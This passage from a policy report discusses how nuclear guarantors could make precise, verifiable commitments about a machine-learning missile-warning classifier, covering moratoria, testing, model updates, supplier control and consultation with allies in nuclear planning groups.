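**Precise wording.** A promise of "human involvement" is too vague for anyone to say for certain when a government has broken it. If a government instead promises that an officer will compare every alert with data from a second kind of sensor, people inside the warning centre will know the day this stops, and some of them may tell a legislator or a journalist. An unreliable guarantor should therefore be more reluctant to make the precise promise. Precision also reduces a reliable guarantor's flexibility, which may be one reason public commitments are so general. The guarantor has to write internal rules that implement its promise, and a more exact promise is easier to compare with those rules.

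### Should there be a moratorium?

A guarantor could also promise to keep the most worrying kinds of AI out of its nuclear command system for a time. In 2023 Saltini proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states quickly agree to a moratorium on putting "high-risk" models into NC3, using a scoring system to decide which models count. Her proposal came out of confidential discussions among experts from those states and two tabletop exercises about crises in which one side believed its adversary had put AI into NC3.

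She argues that deep-learning models are unreliable and opaque, but that states may adopt them before testing them properly because each fears that its rivals will get an advantage first. If so, a shared pause would leave all of them better off than a race. An ally could find a moratorium easier to understand than a promise about human involvement, because it does not require anyone to decide how much involvement is enough. Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses of AI are still a low priority for the Pentagon, so a pause would also require giving up less now than later.

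The opponents' best argument is that AI may make nuclear warning safer. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection. He would restrict its use only in the decision itself. A moratorium would also be as hard to verify as a promise of human control. If the guarantor observed it and an adversary did not, allies who fear abandonment could see the guarantee as weaker. A moratorium might also push AI into the intelligence systems next to NC3, which Saltini herself says can influence nuclear outcomes without being part of the command system. The US Air Force already uses machine learning for network defence, so the United States could violate a badly drafted moratorium as soon as it took effect.

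The technical half of Saltini's case needs updating because it describes the models of 2023. Better models make confident errors less often, but testers still lack examples of real nuclear attacks, so the argument for caution now depends more on the difficulty of testing than on average performance. Her later paper also weakens the case for a broad ban, because it finds AI most beneficial in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and human oversight. A properly supervised warning classifier fits that description quite well.

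A narrow moratorium is therefore worth adopting, while a blanket one would restrict too much. The three Western guarantors could agree, for two years at a time, not to let a generative model write or summarise the assessments and options that reach a leader in a nuclear crisis, and not to send leaders any deep-learning model's warning without an independent check. They would explicitly exempt maintenance and network defence. They would not need Russia or China to join first, since they would give up little military advantage and would address a worry that allies already have. At each renewal date, they would have to report whether testing had improved, rather than letting the pause become permanent or lapse unnoticed.

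### A sample commitment for the warning classifier

The following text is invented for the classifier example and assumes that the United States is the guarantor and that an ally's radar supplies some of the data. The public text should include a clause only if it is already true.

1. *"The United States uses a machine-learning classifier to sort satellite and radar tracks into possible missile attacks and other events."* Naming the system gives the later clauses something definite to apply to. Without it, officials could argue that a promise about human control was never meant for software that only sorts data.

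2. *"The classifier cannot recommend targets or responses, and it cannot send an order to any force."* The word "cannot" makes this a statement about how engineers built the system. "Does not" would describe only current habits, and an update could change those overnight.

3. *"No warning of nuclear attack that comes from the classifier will reach the President, or lead to a change in the readiness of nuclear forces, until a trained officer has compared it with data from another kind of sensor and has judged it credible."* This replaces "human in the loop" with a person, a task and a right to say no. It also covers readiness, which the national commitments omit. It leaves out the officer's time limit and the names of the sensors. The ally's own duty officer is deliberately not on the list, because an ally may want an unchecked alert, marked as such, so that it can start moving people to shelter.

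4. *"If no second sensor is available, the officer will report the warning as unconfirmed."* An adversary would try to jam or destroy sensors at the start of a real attack, so a promise with no provision for this would probably fail on the day it was needed. The clause lets a real warning through, which matters to an ally that fears abandonment, and tells the leaders how much to trust it.

5. *"Officers will regularly review a sample of the tracks that the classifier has labelled harmless."* This deals with the events that software discards before anyone sees them. A sample cannot catch every missed attack in time, and the clause does not claim that it will. Its purpose is to find out whether the classifier has started to make a new kind of mistake, for instance after the ally has upgraded its radar.

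6. *"Only the President, or a lawful successor, can decide to use nuclear weapons, and no weapon will be released until people have acted on that decision."* The first half matches the US–China statement and the second follows the principle in section 1638. Mentioning a successor rules out an automatic response if an attack kills the president, and it also tells an ally that the guarantee would survive the president's death.

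7. *"These rules apply in peacetime, crisis and war. The United States will give allies whose data feed the classifier 90 days' notice of any change or, if war makes this impossible, will tell them within 24 hours of making it."* The exception for war weakens the clause. An absolute promise would be less believable, though, because every ally knows that a government fighting for its survival may change its procedures. The 24-hour limit at least makes silence a breach.

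8. *"An ally may withdraw its data if the United States abandons any of these rules."* This gives the promise a price that does not depend on the guarantor's conscience. The ally should first work out whether it could really afford to use the clause. If withdrawing the radar would leave its own cities with less warning, the guarantor will know that the threat is weak, and the ally may do better to ask for a right to suspend the data for a fixed period while the two governments talk.

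## Disclosing how AI is approved, tested and changed

The sample commitment depends on work that allies never see. Someone has to train the officer who checks the alerts, test the classifier and decide whether a new version is fit to replace the old one. The guarantor can publish its rules for this work and still keep the classifier secret. For example, it could bar any new version from service until a test office outside the warning centre has compared it with the current one, and let the head of that office refuse it. Publishing this rule would show allies who has to approve a new version and who can refuse it, without revealing to adversaries which tracks the office used or where the model goes wrong.

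Rules also stay accurate longer than descriptions. Retraining the classifier makes a description of it obsolete, but a rule about retraining applies to every later version. Following a rule also produces signatures, test reports and refusals that a legislator or inspector can ask to see. A few procedural details need protecting. If the centre always switched versions on the first Monday of a quarter, an adversary might choose that day to act, so the guarantor should publish how often it updates but not the dates.

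### The rules in force in late 2026

Most of the existing American rules that an official could show an ally are under revision. The Pentagon issued the best known, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapon systems, as reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, so it probably does not apply to a classifier that raises alerts but cannot fire anything.

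In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. He set the same deadline for a classified annex and for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could well cover a warning classifier. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". Before quoting an older rule to an ally, an official should find out which of the new documents exist and which are public.

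The rules will probably keep changing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected the policy to change more often than before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American troops, allies and partners if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

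Congress may write the directive's review process into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would do this and also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add limits.

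None of these texts sets rules for AI in nuclear warning. A Federation of American Scientists policy memo proposes filling that gap with a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and in the care of the warhead stockpile. The framework is the most concrete proposal available, and it can be followed throughout a system's life.

### Classifying and approving a use

The first step is to decide how risky a use is. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop rated maintenance and force management as low-risk, and planning, targeting and decision support as high-risk. They judged AI safest where the stakes are low, the results are measurable, real data exist and a person can oversee it. They also counted early warning as a low-stakes use, but they meant older rule-based software that merges streams of data. The classifier, by contrast, learns from few or no real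 attacks, and the officer using it has minutes to check an alert that could start a nuclear crisis. An ally should ask for the reasons behind a risk class as well as the class itself, because a guarantor could rate the classifier low-risk simply because it is used for early warning.

A tool's class should depend on which systems use its output, regardless of which programme pays for it. NC3 has more than 200 programmes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking the command systems of all its services includes NC3, and that a combined version extends to allies. An allied headquarters could therefore adopt a tool as conventional software, and the tool could later contribute to a nuclear warning without anyone having assessed it for that use.

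The workshop report also recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with alternatives, such as a changed procedure or a simpler upgrade, which might give leaders the same extra minutes at less risk. The guarantor can tell an ally which alternatives it considered without revealing anything about the model.

The United States already publishes part of what an ally would want to know about approval. Directive 3000.09 assigns named senior officials to oversee the development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons. Under the Federation's framework, five organisations would write the nuclear equivalent: the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence policy, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework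 with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements and trade-offs.

Under this arrangement, Strategic Command would help write the framework, help apply it and then use the systems, which is a weakness from an ally's point of view. The Federation has a fair reason for including the command, since nobody understands the operations better, but an ally will want to know that somebody outside the command can refuse approval. The name of the office with that power is probably the most useful fact about approval that a guarantor can publish.

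### Testing and certifying it

The Federation's memo recommends three kinds of test. First, evaluators would measure how often a generative model confidently presents false content, using data like those it will handle in service. For the classifier, which generates no text, the equivalent is how often it is confident and wrong. Second, evaluators would watch operators use the system in near-real conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Third, a team would attack the system as an adversary would. The tests on tired operators matter most to an ally that fears entrapment.

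Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, argues for a stricter standard in his chapter of *On the Horizon*, a collection by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025). He says that good average performance is not enough in NC3 and that leaders need assurances about worst-case behaviour, with proof where possible. Engineers can now prove that some kinds of AI system will never fail under stated conditions. For the classifier, they might prove that changing a particular track's measured brightness by less than 1 per cent would not switch its label from "missile" to "debris". The proof would hold only for the conditions they had chosen, and an adversary would look for conditions it did not cover.

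Allies can already find out who does the testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office meant to be independent of the people who build weapons, and the Senate draft would make that office responsible for confirming that AI-enabled systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Arms Control Association reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Allied officials can read the budget, and they would learn more about future testing from a cut of that size than from a new rule.

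Certification is the formal finding that equipment is fit for nuclear use. The US Air Force has public rules for this, which it developed mainly for aircraft, weapons and the equipment that connects them. The rules are meant mainly to prevent the accidental release of a weapon. It is not clear that a warning classifier, which is far removed from any weapon, needs a certificate under such rules, and the Federation's memo does not address this. A guarantor could tell its allies whether the classifier has a nuclear certificate, which version it covers, and what would end it. A certificate that stayed valid after the classifier was retrained would be based on a model no longer in use.

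### Training the officers and watching the system

Workshop participants worried about automation bias and about people losing skills as they rely on machines. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends training in critical thinking for people who work with AI under stress. An ally could ask how often duty officers practise with the classifier giving wrong answers, and how often with it switched off.

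If instructors add false alarms to these drills and record how many the officers pass on as genuine, the guarantor can also estimate the missing factor, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 in the earlier example. The estimate would probably be too low, because officers in a drill expect tricks. The instructors should use a separate copy of the system, since exercise data may have caused the false warning of 1979.

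Once the system is running, someone has to watch for signs that it is going wrong. The Senate draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and return to manual control, and that the weapons supply enough monitoring data for this. The White House memorandum similarly uses "controllability" to mean being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Neither text was written for warning software, but both make reasonable checklists for it. For the classifier, monitoring mostly means reviewing its alerts and discarded tracks once better information arrives. The guarantor can publish how often it conducts these reviews.

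### When the model changes

Suppose the guarantor briefs the ally in January on version 4 of the classifier. In June the guarantor's engineers retrain the model on a year of new launches and put version 5 into service. The ally's plans still rest on version 4, and the ally has no sign that they are out of date.

Version 5 may even be better on average and worse for this ally. Suppose version 4 raised one false alarm a year from 1,000 harmless events, spread evenly. The ally's radar sees 200 of those events, so its region would account for 0.2 false alarms a year. Version 5 raises 0.9 a year, but all of them come from the ally's region, perhaps because the new training data included few tracks from its radar. The guarantor could accurately report a 10 per cent improvement while the ally's false alarms rose to four and a half times their previous rate. Notice of an update should therefore include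 results for the region the ally cares about.

American policy is moving towards faster changes to military software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's version of the defence bill includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Neither measure is about nuclear systems, but a warning centre that buys its software from the same suppliers will face the same pressure to change it quickly.

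Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to run regression tests on software changes made after a weapon has passed its operational tests. These repeat earlier checks to confirm that the new version has not weakened critical safety features. The rule is a good start for a warning classifier too, but it does not require anyone to tell an allied government that the tests took place.

Notifying the ally of every change would not work. If engineers updated the classifier every month and gave 90 days' notice each time, three versions would always be awaiting release, and the ally's staff would soon stop reading the notices. The guarantor can instead sort changes by their effect. Before each release, engineers run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of events and count how often they disagree. The disagreements show how far the new model differs from the one the ally was briefed on, even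 when the two versions have identical overall scores.

| Change | Example | When the ally hears | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on results | A security patch; both versions agree on every test event | Once a year | A count of such changes |
| New alarm threshold | The centre makes the classifier more sensitive as tension rises | The same day, through the duty officers | Whether to expect more or fewer alarms |
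| Retrained model | Engineers add a year of new launches | 30 days before release | Results for the ally's region and new kinds of error |
| New role or weaker human check | The classifier starts to feed a tool that ranks responses | 90 days before release | A fresh approval and a chance to object |

These periods are suggestions. They are meant to give the ally time to act on the news, for example by hiring staff or rewriting a procedure, and a security patch requires neither.

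Requiring 30 days' notice of a change has two drawbacks. First, if an adversary has found a way to fool version 5, waiting 30 days to correct it would leave the ally exposed, so the guarantor should make urgent corrections at once and tell the ally within 24 hours. Second, notices can leak, and an adversary could infer from a hurried update, as from a monthly count of false alarms, that its decoy had worked. Individual notices should therefore go only to cleared staff of allies whose data feed the classifier, and the public should get a yearly summary.

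An ally that upgrades its radar should, in turn, give the guarantor similar notice and supply sample tracks from the new equipment.

### The companies that supply the models

A supplier might also change a model or switch it off. In NSPM-11, President Trump told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps allies indirectly, because a guarantor that must approve every material change at least knows when it has something to report. If the supplier could update the model on its own, the guarantor might unknowingly give its allies false assurances.

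The clause grew out of a dispute over limits on use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful. He then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it sued, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither that story nor the expert commentary on the memorandum mentions nuclear weapons. An official should not tell an ally that a company's terms of service keep its models out of nuclear command.

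Even a contract that did so would be weak reassurance. The ally is not a party to it and could not enforce it, and the government could choose another supplier. Under the memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the authority to set limits on AI in national security belongs with Congress. Limits set by statute would also serve allies better, since they would bind the government whichever company builds the model. A supplier's refusal might be an extra check on a bad administration, but a foreign ministry can hardly plan on a company refusing.

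### Incident reports and withdrawal

Both committees' drafts of the defence bill would create a system for recording AI failures. The Senate's would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House's would also cover vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The committees approved the drafts in June, but that did not make them law, and nobody has proposed opening the records to allies. The Federation's memo has no reporting scheme, though its tests would be much more useful if evaluators could compare the results with failures in service.

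An ally could learn a good deal from how the centre defines an incident. The centre might report none for decades if it counts only the false alarms that reach national leaders, but if it also counts alarms that an officer stopped, allies could see from the yearly figure whether anyone is catching mistakes.

Withdrawing an AI system gets the least attention of any stage. Allies want somebody to be able to switch off a faulty classifier quickly, but they also depend on its warnings. A published procedure should therefore identify who can suspend the system without asking permission and what replaces it. The older rule-based software is the obvious substitute, provided the centre keeps it running and the officers still know how to use it. Nguyen reads the new policy as requiring the government to be able to cut off an AI system "the moment it goes wrong". A monthly shift with the classifier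 off would show whether the warning centre could cope with such a cutoff.

### A public summary for the warning classifier

The guarantor can put all this in a document of about two pages and reissue it every year. The entries below are invented. They assume the United States is the guarantor and omit anything reserved for allies in the earlier scoring table.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| System | Warning classifier, version 5. It replaced version 4 this year. |
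| Purpose | Sorts satellite and radar tracks into possible missile attacks and other events. |
| Excluded functions | It cannot recommend targets or responses, or send an order to any force. |
| Type of software | Deep-learning model. It does not generate text. |
| Risk class | High, because its output can reach national leaders quickly and few real attacks exist to learn from. |
| Alternatives considered | More staff; an upgrade of the older rule-based software. Both were slower in trials. |
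| Approval | The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved version 5 after a review by the policy, test and digital offices. |
| Power to refuse | The head of the test office can block a release. Only the Secretary can overrule, in writing. |
| Tests | Accuracy on past events, trials with tired operators, simulated attacks by an independent team. |
| Results | Version 5 met its limits for false alarms and missed attacks. Allies receive the false-alarm figure in the consultation body. |
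| Limits of the tests | No test used data from a real nuclear attack. Simulated attacks may differ from an adversary's methods. |
| Nuclear certification | Certified for warning use. The certificate covers version 5 only. |
| Human check | An officer compares each alert with another kind of sensor before it goes to national leaders. Officers mark alerts that they cannot confirm. |
| Training | Officers requalify every six months. Drills include false alarms and periods without the classifier. |
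| Monitoring | Analysts review all alerts and a sample of discarded tracks every month. |
| Supplier | A private company built the model. It cannot change or disable the model in service. |
| Changes this year | One retraining; four patches with no effect on test results. |
| Notice to allies | Allies whose data feed the classifier hear of a retraining 30 days before release, or within 24 hours of an urgent correction. |
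| Incidents | Fewer than ten this year, including alarms that officers stopped. The centre investigated all of them. |
| Exceptions | None in force. Any exception will appear here within 30 days, with its end date. |
| Suspension | The senior duty officer can switch the classifier off. The rule-based software then takes over. |
| Authority for these rules | Department policy. The Secretary can change it after giving allies 90 days' notice. |
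| Next summary | Within 12 months, or sooner if the classifier's role changes. |

The most useful entries for allies are those a government would least like to fill in, such as the limits of its tests or an exception in force. Omissions are also informative, because if one year's summary lists no exceptions and the next year's leaves out the field, allies know to ask about exceptions.

### How published rules fail

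Published rules don't show whether people follow them. Directive 3000.09 is nearly 14 years old, yet the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An ally can read the procedure but cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped anything. A published yearly count of review outcomes would fix this. For example, "Twelve proposals reviewed, eight approved, three sent back, one refused" would reveal no secrets and would show that reviewers sometimes refuse proposals.

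The public version of a rule can also be older than the one in force. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Allies without access to it learned of the change in June from a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine covers targeting in general, and the report does not mention nuclear forces, but an ally that reads one thing in a public document and another in the press will wonder about the nuclear rules as well.

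The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and allies may not learn of it. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a provision that obliges the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers, but allies have no claim to that notice. NSPM-11's rules on exceptions serve a different purpose but are a better model. Agencies may keep an otherwise barred contractor for no more than a year at a time, and the agency head must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver for nuclear warning software should also have an end date and named recipients for its notice, including the ally whose radar is involved. The two governments should agree on these terms in peacetime, because officials are most likely to sign a waiver in a crisis, when they are least likely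 to remember whom to tell.

A new government can drop the rules. President Biden signed the previous memorandum on AI in national security in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes, and Trump rescinded it and "associated guidance" less than 20 months later. That guidance presumably includes a companion framework that had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from steps critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The framework had turned the 2022 promise into an internal rule. The public promise remained in place after the change of president, but an ally should ask which internal rule now carries it out. A statute would be harder to drop, as would a rule written into the agreement under which the ally shares its radar data, because the guarantor could not change that rule without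 the ally knowing.

The last failure can happen even if everyone follows the rules. Testers have no data from real attacks, so the classifier's certificate could give allies more confidence than the evidence supports. Participants in the Federation's workshop raised a similar worry about planning tools, which they thought would need data based on ground truth instead of theory. NSPM-11 provides for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it, but a range cannot supply an adversary's secret tactics. An ally whose radar observes an adversary's test launches may hold recordings that the guarantor lacks. It could offer some for testing, on condition that engineers never train the model on them, and ask in return for its staff to be present when the test office runs the new version.

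## Consulting allies in nuclear planning groups

An ally that wants its staff present when the guarantor tests a new warning classifier would usually ask through a nuclear consultation body. NATO has had one since 1966 and South Korea since 2023. Japan and the United States hold a regular dialogue, and Britain and France now coordinate with each other. The founders of these forums had bombs, aircraft and targets in mind, so officials have to work out where to raise questions about software.

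### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

In the early 1960s NATO's non-nuclear members, West Germany above all, wanted more say over the American weapons they relied on. Washington proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries, but few allies wanted it. In December 1966 NATO's defence ministers chose consultation instead. They set up one committee open to every ally and a smaller Nuclear Planning Group, which did the detailed work and admitted only countries in NATO's integrated military structure. France had left that structure the same year. According to NATO's history of the group, the ministers were following the advice of a committee under Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary.

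Every NATO ally except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO says the group covers nuclear policy, planning, force posture, capabilities and exercises "in peacetime, crisis and conflict". Defence ministers hold its top-level meetings, ambassadors and a staff group prepare their work, and a High Level Group of senior officials advises them. Members discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons, but the United States keeps full custody of its bombs in Europe, according to a NATO factsheet. Each of the alliance's three nuclear powers alone decides whether to use its own weapons.

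Members also see only part of the nuclear planning. Hanbyeol Sohn, a professor at South Korea's national defence university, writes that American allies receive political assurances but have had limited access to discussions of targets, plans for nuclear use and decisions in particular scenarios (Sohn (2026), in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*).

On 18 June 2026, ministers in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group issued their first public statement in 19 years, according to LRT's *NATO breaks 19-year silence on nuclear deterrence as allies pledge modernisation* (2026). They agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning capacity. NATO (2026) reported that the High Level Group met on 21 October in Helsinki, Finland, which had joined the alliance three years earlier.

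### South Korea's group and its guidelines

In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. The two governments created the Nuclear Consultative Group to carry out the declaration, and it first met that July.

A year later the two defence ministries signed guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula. The text is not public. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Joseph R. Biden of the United States* (2024), Presidents Biden and Yoon said that the document guided the alliance's policy and military authorities. They also listed the work still to do, including information sharing, consultation in a crisis, nuclear and strategic planning, exercises, and South Korean support for American nuclear operations.

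Officials call allies' non-nuclear support for nuclear missions conventional-nuclear integration. Sohn describes South Korea's contribution as surveillance, precision strikes and air defence, an idea that draws on a NATO scheme in which allies' conventional aircraft support nuclear missions. A South Korean missile might, for example, destroy a radar that threatened an American bomber. Both countries' crews would then depend on the same timetable, and probably on some of the same planning software.

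Integration has been slower than the statements imply. Hyeyeon Yi, a South Korean naval officer, criticizes high-level talks for lacking a clear route to military integration in a paper for an American weapons laboratory (Yi (2025), in *ROK-U.S. CNI and Extended Deterrence Credibility*). South Korea hosts no American nuclear weapons and has no plans to buy aircraft that could carry them, so she expects the two countries to operate their forces separately and share information. But South Korea has had its own Strategic Command since October 2024, which gives American planners a counterpart.

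The U.S.-South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group met four times in its first 18 months and twice in the next 17, during which new presidents took office in both countries. At the sixth meeting, on 11 June 2026, the two sides signed security guidelines for protecting the information they exchange, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). The statement's list of the group's work omits nuclear and strategic planning, which was on the 2024 list. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission may mean nothing, but South Korean officials should ask about it. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that a seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December.

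### Japan, Britain and France

Japan and the United States have held an Extended Deterrence Dialogue since 2010. In December 2024 they announced guidelines for it, also unpublished, which cover consultation, communication and public messaging. They met in Tokyo in June 2026 and reaffirmed their commitment to North Korea's "complete denuclearization", according to The Korea Times' *US, Japan reaffirm commitment to N. Korea's 'complete denuclearization'* (2026). Yi notes that Japan has no official position on conventional-nuclear integration, so its officials have less reason than South Korea's to ask about American planning tools, though they have just as much reason to ask about warning.

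The Northwood Declaration of July 2025 differs in that it links two guarantors, Britain and France. No protected ally has a seat on its steering group, which is under the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office. Wilton Park's *Europe's nuclear future* (2025), a report on a conference about extended deterrence, calls the declaration France's first formal nuclear weapons cooperation with another state and an important step, but not a full replacement for the American guarantee. Some participants noted that neither country has a comprehensive public nuclear doctrine. France stays out of the Nuclear Planning Group, so a Polish official has no established multilateral forum for asking about French warning software. President Macron's forward deterrence could create one if allies ask for it while he is still negotiating the terms.

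### Whether AI is on the agenda

There is very little public sign that the United States consults allies about AI in nuclear planning groups. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 list of the US–South Korean group's work includes AI. The Polish government's summary of the commitments NATO's ministers made in June, *NATO defence ministers meeting in Brussels* (2026), does not mention it either. The Wilton Park report's one sentence on the subject is that rapid progress in AI could bring unexpected challenges and that the alliance needs to be more robust against them. That sentence concerns technology in general, not what the United States has put into its own warning centres.

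This silence is weak evidence that the group has not discussed AI, because its agendas are secret. The group published no ministerial statement for 19 years, so it would be unlikely to announce a briefing on a classifier. Before proposing the subject as new, officials in an allied ministry should ask their own delegation whether it has come up.

### What consultation has done for confidence

None of the researchers cited here has measured an ally's confidence before and after it joined a consultation body. The historical evidence only loosely supports the value of consultation. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, less than three years after the planning group's creation, and no non-nuclear member of the group has built a bomb. South Korea, which had no such forum, began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s. But West Germany also had large American forces and thousands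 of nuclear weapons nearby, while the United States had just withdrawn a division from South Korea. Troop levels may have mattered much more than consultation.

Allies' demand for seats is somewhat better evidence that consultation builds confidence. Walberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* recounts that the planning group was open to every ally by 1979, and that Iceland, which has no armed forces, began to observe some meetings in 1987. Taking part requires staff and security clearances and brings a share of the political blame for nuclear policy, so governments must get something from it. That might be influence or status as much as confidence. Denmark and Greece used the meetings partly to record reservations, which suggests that even a government that disagrees can value a seat.

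South Korea's experience shows that consultation can also raise expectations. Sohn calls the Nuclear Consultative Group a meaningful first step that still lacks operational depth, and he wants much more. He cites the former Pentagon official Brad Roberts's distinction between American officials, who judge their forces sufficient to deter North Korea, and South Koreans, who ask whether the arrangement satisfies them. More briefings on sufficiency would not answer the South Koreans' question. No one has tested whether taking part in consultations reduces the fear of unwanted nuclear use that Sukin found among South Koreans. It might if people believe their government could object, but it could also increase the fear by making the guarantee look more automatic.

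Allied experts now want earlier and more practical involvement. Sohn wants South Korea to join in designing strategy from the start, with standing protocols for crisis consultation and a regular joint assessment of the deterrent. He also wants advance consultation on when American submarines and bombers visit. Yi wants concrete steps to integrate forces. Participants at the Wilton Park conference wanted steady dialogue in NATO's existing groups and a higher "nuclear IQ" among political leaders. Offering an American view, Gasser (2025) similarly recommends defining allied roles in advance and holding realistic exercises in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*.

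None of them asks about algorithms, which gives some support to the view that software hardly matters. But Sohn wants consultation rights at every stage of "threat assessment", and a warning classifier would be part of that stage. A government that won those rights but never asked about the classifier would not be using them fully.

### Ways to bring AI into the forums

The easiest option is a standing agenda item. Once a year the guarantor would present its public summary and the test results suitable for the whole body, and allies would ask questions. The fixed date would make it awkward for the guarantor to drop the subject. If public statements mention the item, though, allies will read any later omission as a signal. When wording on the North Korean threat disappeared from the US–South Korean group's 2025 statement and returned in June 2026, the Korean press reported it (Herald Business'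 *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*).

A standing agenda item also comes up too rarely to cover every software update before its release. If the body meets every six months and the guarantor gives 30 days' notice before releasing a retrained model, the chance that a meeting falls within the notice period is about 30/182, or one in six. With 90 days' notice, the chance is still only about half. Ministers can review a year's changes, but someone else has to handle the individual notices.

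A technical subgroup could do that. NATO has a precedent in the Ad Hoc Working Group of national representatives that advises the High Level Group on specific issues. For the classifier, the subgroup might consist of two or three cleared people from each ally whose radar supplies data. They could meet by secure video within days of a notice, compare the new version's results for their region, and tell their ministers whether to worry. The security guidelines that South Korea and the United States signed in June 2026 could provide a legal basis for a similar subgroup between those two countries.

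Small allies may have nobody who understands both machine learning and missile warning, although neighbours such as the Baltic states could share an expert. Engineers who meet often may also start to defend the system when their own ministries question it. Rotating the members every three years would reduce this risk, but the group would lose some expertise.

Joint exercises let participants see how the classifier, the officers and the telephone lines work together, which they cannot learn from a document. South Korea and the United States already hold regular table-top exercises and simulations across their governments, so they could add a machine-generated warning to an existing scenario. As in the duty officers' own drills, the classifier should sometimes be wrong, raising a false alarm in one exercise and missing an attack in another.

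The organisers would again need a separate copy of the system. A classifier trained partly on simulations may also perform better in a simulated war than in a real one. Allies should treat a good result as evidence about the people and procedures, but only as weak evidence about the model.

**Allied liaison officers.** An ally could post an officer to the guarantor's warning centre, much as Canadians serve in NORAD. The officer would see alerts as they arrived, know the duty staff and have an open line home. No other option gives an ally so much information so quickly. But staffing a desk day and night takes five or six officers, allowing for leave, and the guarantor could not fit desks for 30 allies into one room. It could also ask the officer to leave when the discussion turned to its own forces. Liaison officers make most sense for an ally whose radar feeds the classifier, and neighbouring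 allies could share a desk.

**Rules for the ally's data.** An ally that contributes radar tracks can attach conditions to them. The United States, Japan and South Korea have shared real-time warning data on North Korean missiles since December 2023, so an agreement about a classifier would extend an existing practice. It should settle at least these points:

- The guarantor may use the tracks for warning. Using them to train a model needs separate consent.
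- Any alert that relies on the ally's tracks goes to the ally at the same moment as to the guarantor's own officers.
- The guarantor asks before it passes the tracks, or a model trained on them, to a third country. South Korea may not want its radar's habits to be visible in software that Japan uses.
- Each side tells the other before it changes the radar or the model.
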